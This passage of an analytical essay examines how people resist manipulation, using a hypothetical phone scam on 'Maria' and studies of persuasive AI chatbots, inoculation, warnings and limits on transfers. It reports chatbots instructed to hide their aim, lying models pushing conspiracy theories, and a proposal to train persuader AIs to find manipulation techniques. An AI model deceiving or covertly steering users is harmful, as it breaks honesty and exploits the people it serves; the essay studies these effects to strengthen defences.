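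The evolutionary argument requires only that listening benefits people on average, so some people could still lose everything to a swindler. And vigilance presumably developed among people who met repeatedly and could find out who had lied to them, but Maria has never met the caller and may never hear of him again. Checking plausibility also doesn't help when a manipulator makes no claim, as with a pre-ticked box on a web page.

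### Mistaking one's own answer for a stranger's

Studies of advice usually find that people move only 20% to 30% of the way from their own estimate towards somebody else's. An obvious explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the other person's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation by tricking participants in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*.

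In four experiments, 299 Americans estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers next to one that supposedly came from another participant, and could revise their own. On most questions, the other answer was actually the correct figure. But on one or two, the researchers switched the labels, so participants saw their own answer labeled as the other participant's and a different number labeled as their own.

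Suppose a participant guessed 80 for Japan and 68 for Russia. In the second experiment, the screen would then tell her that she had said 68 for Japan and that someone else had said 80. If people favour their own opinions because they know the reasons for them, she should return to 80, because her reasons led her to that number. The table shows how far people moved towards the "stranger's" answer, excluding those who said they had noticed the trick.

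| Experiment | People who hadn't noticed | Ordinary questions | Switched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary number shown as the participant's own | 76 | 23% | 39% |
| Participant's answers to two questions mixed up | 84 | 20% | 26% |
| The same, with both numbers lowered by 1 | 33 | 17% | 29% |
| Mixed-up answers, with instructions to reply as fast as possible | 37 | 16% | 22% |

People stayed closer to the number they believed was theirs, even when it wasn't. Time pressure didn't weaken this preference, so it probably doesn't depend on people inventing reasons for "their" answer. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to discount what others tell them unless they have grounds for trust or hear a good argument, a habit they call vigilant conservatism.

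*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) challenges this interpretation. It found that people gave less weight to relevant information that someone else had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. The gap remained even when they watched the other person's information appear. People have little reason to distrust what they have seen themselves, so at least part of the discount seems to be a preference for their own discoveries. This preference could still protect them from liars, but only by accident, and it would make them discount information from honest people just as much.

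A manipulator could also take advantage of the preference. If people defend whatever they believe is their own opinion, the caller would do better to tell Maria, "As you said earlier, safety matters more to you than the rate," than to recommend the fund. Trouche and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people argued for the opposite of an opinion they had given minutes before, because the researchers had secretly altered their answers. A persuader can also overcome the discount with trust, which a romance scammer spends weeks building, or with arguments, which a chatbot can produce on demand.

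### Refusing to follow a convincing argument

Mercier thinks people should respond to good arguments, but Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, defends people who don't. When he was young, Alexander read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He later read other eccentric historians, and each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for a theory that contradicted the others. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and since then he has sided with the professors, whatever anyone argues.

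By Bayes' rule, an argument's persuasiveness is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions tend to have more persuasive arguments than false ones. If a false theory would have sounded equally convincing, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should not change her belief. In the chatbot experiments, when the model was free to lie, it argued people into conspiracy theories about as easily as out of them. Someone talking to such a model about a subject she can't check would therefore learn little from finding it convincing.

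Alexander estimates that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, acting on every argument they can't answer is the wrong strategy. The figure is rhetorical, but the rule of not acting on an argument just because you can't answer it does have an advantage over careful thinking, which can make a persuader's false but well-made arguments more effective. Maria can say that everything the caller says makes sense and still decline. But how well the rule works depends on the beliefs she falls back on. Someone who grew up in a cult and refuses to hear arguments against it is following the same rule. Alexander accepts a related drawback, because the people who discover that something everyone believes is wrong are those who never learned this helplessness.

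### Motivated reasoning

So far the discount has depended on where a claim comes from. Many psychologists believe it also depends on whether people like the conclusion. In motivated reasoning, a person weighs evidence to reach the conclusion she wants.

In the standard account, which Ziva Kunda gave in 1990, people can't simply believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer. Their wishes affect which memories they search and which rules they apply, and so how easily they find a justification. In one of her experiments, people read that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's coffee drinking made no such difference.

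Dan Kahan explains stubbornness by group loyalty rather than comfort. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it, so she has a good reason to share her group's view. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. He and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, numerate people did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the handgun table than the least numerate did.

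If Kahan is right, this sort of stubbornness protects someone's place in her group and has little to do with truth. It would stop outsiders from persuading her but leave her open to a manipulator who seems to be a member.

### Different starting points

James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) objected that such results don't require a motive. People with different politics also start an experiment with different beliefs about the facts, and it's reasonable to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts what one already has grounds to believe.

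Suppose Ann thinks it 80% likely that a handgun ban reduces crime, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. Neither wants a particular answer to be true. They both read a study reporting that the ban works. Before reading it, each thought it 50% likely that the study was sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gets it half the time. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| | Ann | Ben |
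|---|---|---|
| Belief that the ban works, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Belief that the study is sound, after reading | 62% | 29% |
| Belief that the ban works, after reading | 92% | 43% |

Ann now thinks the study is probably sound and Ben thinks it's probably worthless, which motivated reasoning would also predict. Likewise, a numerate person in Kahan's experiment might have checked a table twice if its result was surprising and once if it was expected. To show that motives matter, researchers would have to compare people with the same prior beliefs but different wishes, which is difficult because people's wishes may have shaped those beliefs years earlier.

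But Ben also moved towards the study's conclusion, even though he thought the study was poor, and he moved further than Ann. How people's beliefs move is a better test of how much stubbornness protects them. If identity made people immune to unwelcome evidence, their beliefs would stay the same or move away from it.

For some years, it seemed that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it. Psychologists call this the backfire effect. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published five experiments with more than 10,000 people, covering 52 topics on which a correction might have backfired, and found no correction that reliably did. Nyhan later wrote that backfire doesn't explain why false beliefs last, and pointed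 instead to how quickly the benefits of corrections fade.

The campaign advertisements Coppock studied had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and his book *Persuasion in Parallel* reports the same pattern in many other survey experiments. If an article moves supporters of a policy from 80 to 84 on a 100-point scale, it may move opponents from 20 to 24. The two sides are still 60 points apart, so each can conclude that facts make no difference to the other.

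Opponents of a message aren't immune to it. Their main protection is that most messages move everybody only a little, so a persuader has no easy way to make a group change sides.

### Whether the chatbot results refute motivated reasoning

Rand has argued that experiments with chatbots also count against the theory. He was a senior author of two papers published in December 2025, one on the 707 British political issues and one on elections. AFP reported in Vanguard that chatbots in the election experiments moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Chatbots that couldn't use facts did much worse. Rand told AFP that these results "go against the dominant narrative in political psychology", in which people ignore facts that conflict with their identity.

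Porter agreed, saying in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that people don't reject facts merely because the facts conflict with their beliefs. The results count heavily against the strong claim that partisans ignore opposing facts. But they don't refute Kunda, who expected people to accept an unwelcome conclusion when they couldn't find a respectable reason to reject it. A chatbot that answers every objection with another statistic makes such reasons hard to find.

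A milder version of Kahan's theory could also still be true. About one in 25 Americans said they would vote differently, compared with about one in ten people in Canada and Poland. The largest shift came in an experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics. Opinions moved least in a presidential contest between two very well-known candidates, where party identity is strong, and most on an unfamiliar question. Loyalty could explain the difference, but so could knowledge, since people who already know a lot about a candidate have less to learn. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits the second explanation. Rand's own objection to the older studies also applies here, because the experiments didn't separate what people wanted to believe from what they already believed.

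People can also protect a belief by avoiding the conversation, which paid participants had little reason to do. The results therefore show that attention to the facts can overcome partisan resistance for a while, but they provide little evidence about how people's motives affect which facts they attend to.

### What the filter blocks and what it lets through

Stubbornness that doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones also blocks corrections. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the advice on ordinary questions was correct, but people moved only about a fifth of the way towards it. In two of the experiments, their first estimates were off by about eight years on average. Someone who starts eight years off and moves a fifth of the way is still 6.4 years off. Averaging their answer with the advice would have left them four years off.

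Stubbornness becomes dangerous once a manipulator has succeeded. Suppose the caller has made Maria 90% sure that the fund is sound, and her daughter then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the fund is a fraud. Given its full weight, that evidence would cut Maria's confidence to 31%. If the stubbornness that made her slow to believe the caller also leads her to give the evidence only 0.3 of its weight, she stays 79% confident and probably leaves her money where it is.

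A manipulator can also choose claims that the filter won't stop. As Mercier argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with their beliefs. They check a false message less carefully when it fits those beliefs. If Maria already thinks that banks treat loyal customers badly, the caller can make up a story about a bank that did, and she has little reason to question it.

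A manipulator doesn't have to make anything up either. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke studied what happens when people receive only the information that fits their views, as readers of a partisan newspaper might. Many participants treated what they saw as if it were everything. Suppose six economists estimate that a tax will change employment by −3%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 2% and 3%. The average is zero, but a newspaper whose readers dislike the tax prints only the three negative estimates. A reader who takes them at face value concludes that the tax will cut employment by 2%, and she may make this mistake even if she checks each printed estimate carefully.

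Flattering someone's beliefs is a poor way to reverse them. It is mainly useful for strengthening a belief or attaching a request to it, as campaigners do when they present an economic policy as patriotic. A chatbot that users reward for agreeing with them could strengthen their beliefs without anyone planning it. The caller only needs to attach a request. He can tell Maria that she's right to be wary of people who phone about investments, that most of them are crooks, and that this is why she should move her savings somewhere safe today.

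## Whether a defender must guard against each weakness separately

Maria could protect herself from the caller by learning to spot his tactics one at a time, starting with false scarcity. She could also adopt rules that work against any tactic, such as distrusting anyone who phones about investments, waiting a week before signing, asking her daughter, or keeping her savings in an account that lets her move only a little at a time. Premise 5, that the defender must guard against each weakness separately, is true only if such rules fail.

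Suppose again that the caller has 20 independent levers, each with a 5% chance of working on her.

| Maria's defence | Caller's chance of getting the money |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Complete immunity to one lever | 62% |
| Complete immunity to ten levers | 40% |
| A warning that halves the success rate of every lever | 40% |
| A bank check that stops half of all fraudulent transfers | 32% |

A general warning that only half works protects Maria as well as perfect immunity to ten levers, but it becomes less useful as the number of levers grows. With 60 levers, the caller would succeed 78% of the time if Maria were warned and 95% of the time if she weren't. The bank's check would still halve his chances, provided he can't try again after the bank stops him.

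### Inoculation against arguments and techniques

Training people to resist one argument may also protect them against others. McGuire, who described persuasion as a chain of steps, also proposed in 1961 that people can build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a virus after a vaccine. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a treatment with two parts: a warning that someone will try to change the person's mind, and a refutation of a weakened version of the argument. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found "umbrella protection", meaning that people also resisted arguments the treatment hadn't mentioned.

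Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden applied the method to manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments. In their online game Bad News, players learn common tricks by playing the role of a misinformation producer. A later project showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. *ShieldUp!* (2025) applies the idea to fraud, on the theory that people who know how scammers manipulate their victims will recognise unfamiliar scams.

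The protection doesn't always extend far. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters, some of whom read articles that refuted election rumours in advance. The articles reduced belief in the rumours and raised confidence in national elections, but only the effect on the rumours lasted until the second survey later that month. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a treatment that taught people to judge accuracy helped with only one of four types of statement, false claims in favour of delaying climate action.

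### Better judgement or more suspicion

Inoculation could also work by making people more suspicious of everything. Suppose Maria reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After training, she believes only two of the false ones. If she still believes eight of the true ones, her judgement has improved. If she now believes only six, she is just more suspicious, and she classifies 14 of the 20 correctly, the same as before. In a study that used only false headlines, both outcomes would count as successes.

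In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) separated the two outcomes by reanalysing five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart but called more of both false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that disbelieving the truth can be more harmful than believing a falsehood, for example when someone rejects good evidence about a vaccine.

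A larger reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved judgement without making people more suspicious overall. Van der Linden co-wrote it, so an independent check would be useful. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and also found that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation (d = −0.36) and raised belief in accurate information (d = 0.20). On balance, the evidence now favours a real but modest improvement.

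Recognising a technique is only part of judging a claim, because honest people use the same techniques. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 7,286 people in which inoculation made participants better at spotting emotional manipulation. They got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people the whole list of persuasion strategies at once. They used a language model to label the strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims across 51 languages and sorted them into 13 groups, which covered more than 99.9% of the claims. They randomly assigned 749 Americans to different briefings. The full briefing described all 13 groups and reminded people that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false.

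Participants rated how believable true and false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The full briefing widened the gap between the two ratings by 0.23 points on average, which could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and almost zero for familiar ones. Belief in true claims didn't change. Participants also showed little sign of using the briefing. When explaining their ratings of false claims, briefed participants named one of the strategies 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those with no briefing.

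So teaching the techniques can achieve little even if the list is short. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, but fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false or misleading. If true claims appeal to authority just as often, noticing the appeal gives Maria no reason to doubt the claim.

### Warnings about the persuader

Someone who knows a speaker wants to persuade her can be careful without identifying his technique. In the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, people learn over their lives how persuaders operate and become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Jack Brehm's older theory of reactance gives a more emotional explanation, in which people push back because they feel pressured.

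Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what people need to know about a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, like the labels used under the European Union's AI Act. A third group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

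The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with the AI notice, so the notice made no real difference. People learned little from it, since at least 98% of every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to a chatbot. Showing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Professional canvassers achieved a similar shift (6.9 points) in the debater experiments, although the issues differed.

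People who saw the instructions reported noticing the persuasion more and arguing back more, but weren't noticeably angrier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance. But the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so we can't tell whether arguing back caused the resistance.

Maria's caller won't tell her what his instructions are, so a useful warning has to work without his help. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their short text explains that language models can sound confident while being inaccurate, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

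In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants in the second experiment also received a specific warning about which side the AI would take.

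The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% overall, leaving just over half of it (plausible range 40% to 63%). In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and one that also disclosed the AI's side reduced it by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentage reduction did not vary significantly between topics or between factual and emotional appeals. This is direct evidence against premise 5, because a one-paragraph warning weakened quite different means of persuasion.

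The true reduction may be larger. People with extreme opinions tend to give more moderate answers when asked again, and because the AI usually argued towards the middle, the researchers would have counted that drift as persuasion. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and its effect may fade as people get used to it. The study hadn't yet undergone peer review.

### What warnings cost

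Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered trust in AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but every participant talked to an AI that was trying to change their mind, so the experiments don't show whether the warning would also halve the effect of honest advice. If it would, it could make a conspiracy believer resist a chatbot's accurate facts as much as it makes Maria resist a swindler.

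In a 2020 study by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, cited by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot used facts in its arguments, so some of what its warned listeners discounted may have been true.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a longer lesson. In a 15-minute game, players act as a language model in training, choosing first the next word and then the answers that people will like best. The researchers compared people who played the game with people who watched a video about the history of AI, 274 in all. Each person then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. No real money changed hands.

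Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, which would turn an even chance into a 37% chance. This estimate is very uncertain. Success rates fell for both the charity and the swindler. Players who did pay gave the charity more and the swindler less than people who had watched the video, which may suggest better judgement. But few people paid the swindler, so this difference could easily be chance.

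Warnings also work better in some settings than in others. They made little difference in the bookselling experiments, perhaps because someone with no strong preference between two novels has little reason to resist, even when she knows a seller is steering her.

### Making the persuader tell the truth

A developer can also restrict the AI itself. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only true claims, which sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. This defence guards against many persuasion tactics at once, because invented dangers, experts and satisfied customers all break the same rule. It also protects people who don't realise they need protection.

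Unlike general suspicion, the rule did not blunt honest persuasion, and the model still argued people out of the theories about as well as before. Correcting the false claims afterwards was just as selective. It undid the effect of models that had promoted a theory, but belief stayed lower when the corrected claims came from models that had argued against one. The correction may have worked partly as a warning about the source, because participants also learned that the AI had misled them.

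Neither defence deals with selective truth. Even under the accuracy rule, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 5 points. Checking each statement would not reveal the withdrawal fee that Maria's caller leaves out. A checker would also have to know enough about funds to recognise what an honest adviser would have mentioned.

### Using AI to find the techniques first

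If people can't list the techniques that an advanced AI might use, another AI could look for them. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes doing so in four steps:

1. Developers train a persuader AI, in a secure setting, to convince people of both true and false statements whose truth is already known.
2. An analyser AI studies the conversations and identifies manipulation techniques that humans can understand.
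3. Developers train simpler detector AIs to recognise those techniques.
4. The detectors alert users and help train other AIs to avoid the techniques.

Developers would repeat the process for each new generation of AI, so that defenders see its techniques before the public does. Davidson hopes that people are very vulnerable to a few techniques and much less vulnerable to the next best ones, because then fixing a few weaknesses would add a lot of protection for little effort.

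Guarding against weaknesses one at a time helps much only if a few of them account for most of the risk. Suppose a caller tries 20 techniques on Maria, one with a 30% chance of working and 19 with a 1% chance each. If they succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 42%, and blocking the strongest cuts it to 17%. If all 20 have a 5% chance, blocking any one of them cuts the overall chance only from 64% to 62%. Results from experiments on human persuaders are closer to the second case, since few techniques stand out and most vary in strength from one setting to the next. These experiments can't rule out that a more capable AI would find a much stronger technique.

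Davidson accepts that the method has limits. A technique may work only in a context that the tests didn't cover, or be too complex for humans to understand. A detector that looks for techniques may also miss an AI that never mentions anything good about a group it wants to undermine. Davidson doesn't expect the method to work on superintelligent AI.

Wei Dai asked in the comments whether it would work for philosophical questions, where nobody has a reliable list of true and false statements to train on or a clear idea of which arguments count as manipulation. His objection matters for Christiano's worry about asymmetric persuasion because what people should ultimately value is one such question.

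Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that the research would hand powerful techniques to criminals and politicians. Guo and colleagues tested a mild version of this danger with simulated readers. When a language model used their list of strategies to write false claims, the readers' average rating rose from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7. Briefing the readers on the same list more than cancelled this increase. Publishing a list may therefore help defenders overall, but only those who read it. People also learned far less from the briefing than the simulated readers did.

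### Defences that work after persuasion has succeeded

A warning depends on Maria's own judgement. If the caller convinces her that it doesn't apply to him, all 20 of his levers work as well as they did before. A romance scammer has weeks to do this. Her rule about waiting has the same weakness if she can break it herself. For example, the caller might say that her bank will advise her to wait because it wants to keep her money.

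A limit that somebody else enforces still works when the victim is completely convinced. Suppose Maria has £40,000 and her bank lets her send a new recipient no more than £1,000 a week. A fraudulent caller needs 40 weeks to take everything, whichever weakness he exploits. The limit only slows the theft, so somebody still has to discover it. If Maria or her daughter does so after four weeks, Maria has lost a tenth of her savings.

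A second opinion helps to the extent that it is independent of the first. The caller would have to persuade Maria's daughter as well, and if he has the same 64% chance with each of them, his chance of persuading both is 41%. But if Maria and her daughter consult the same chatbot, and its developer or someone else has instructed it to favour the fund, they may get the same bad advice.

These protections work only when the manipulation leads to an action that someone can delay, limit or refuse. A bank can hold a transfer, and a company can require two people to approve a payment, but nobody can impose a waiting period on a change of opinion. If a chatbot gradually shifts someone's political views with selected facts, the remaining general defences are distrust of the source and contact with people who disagree.
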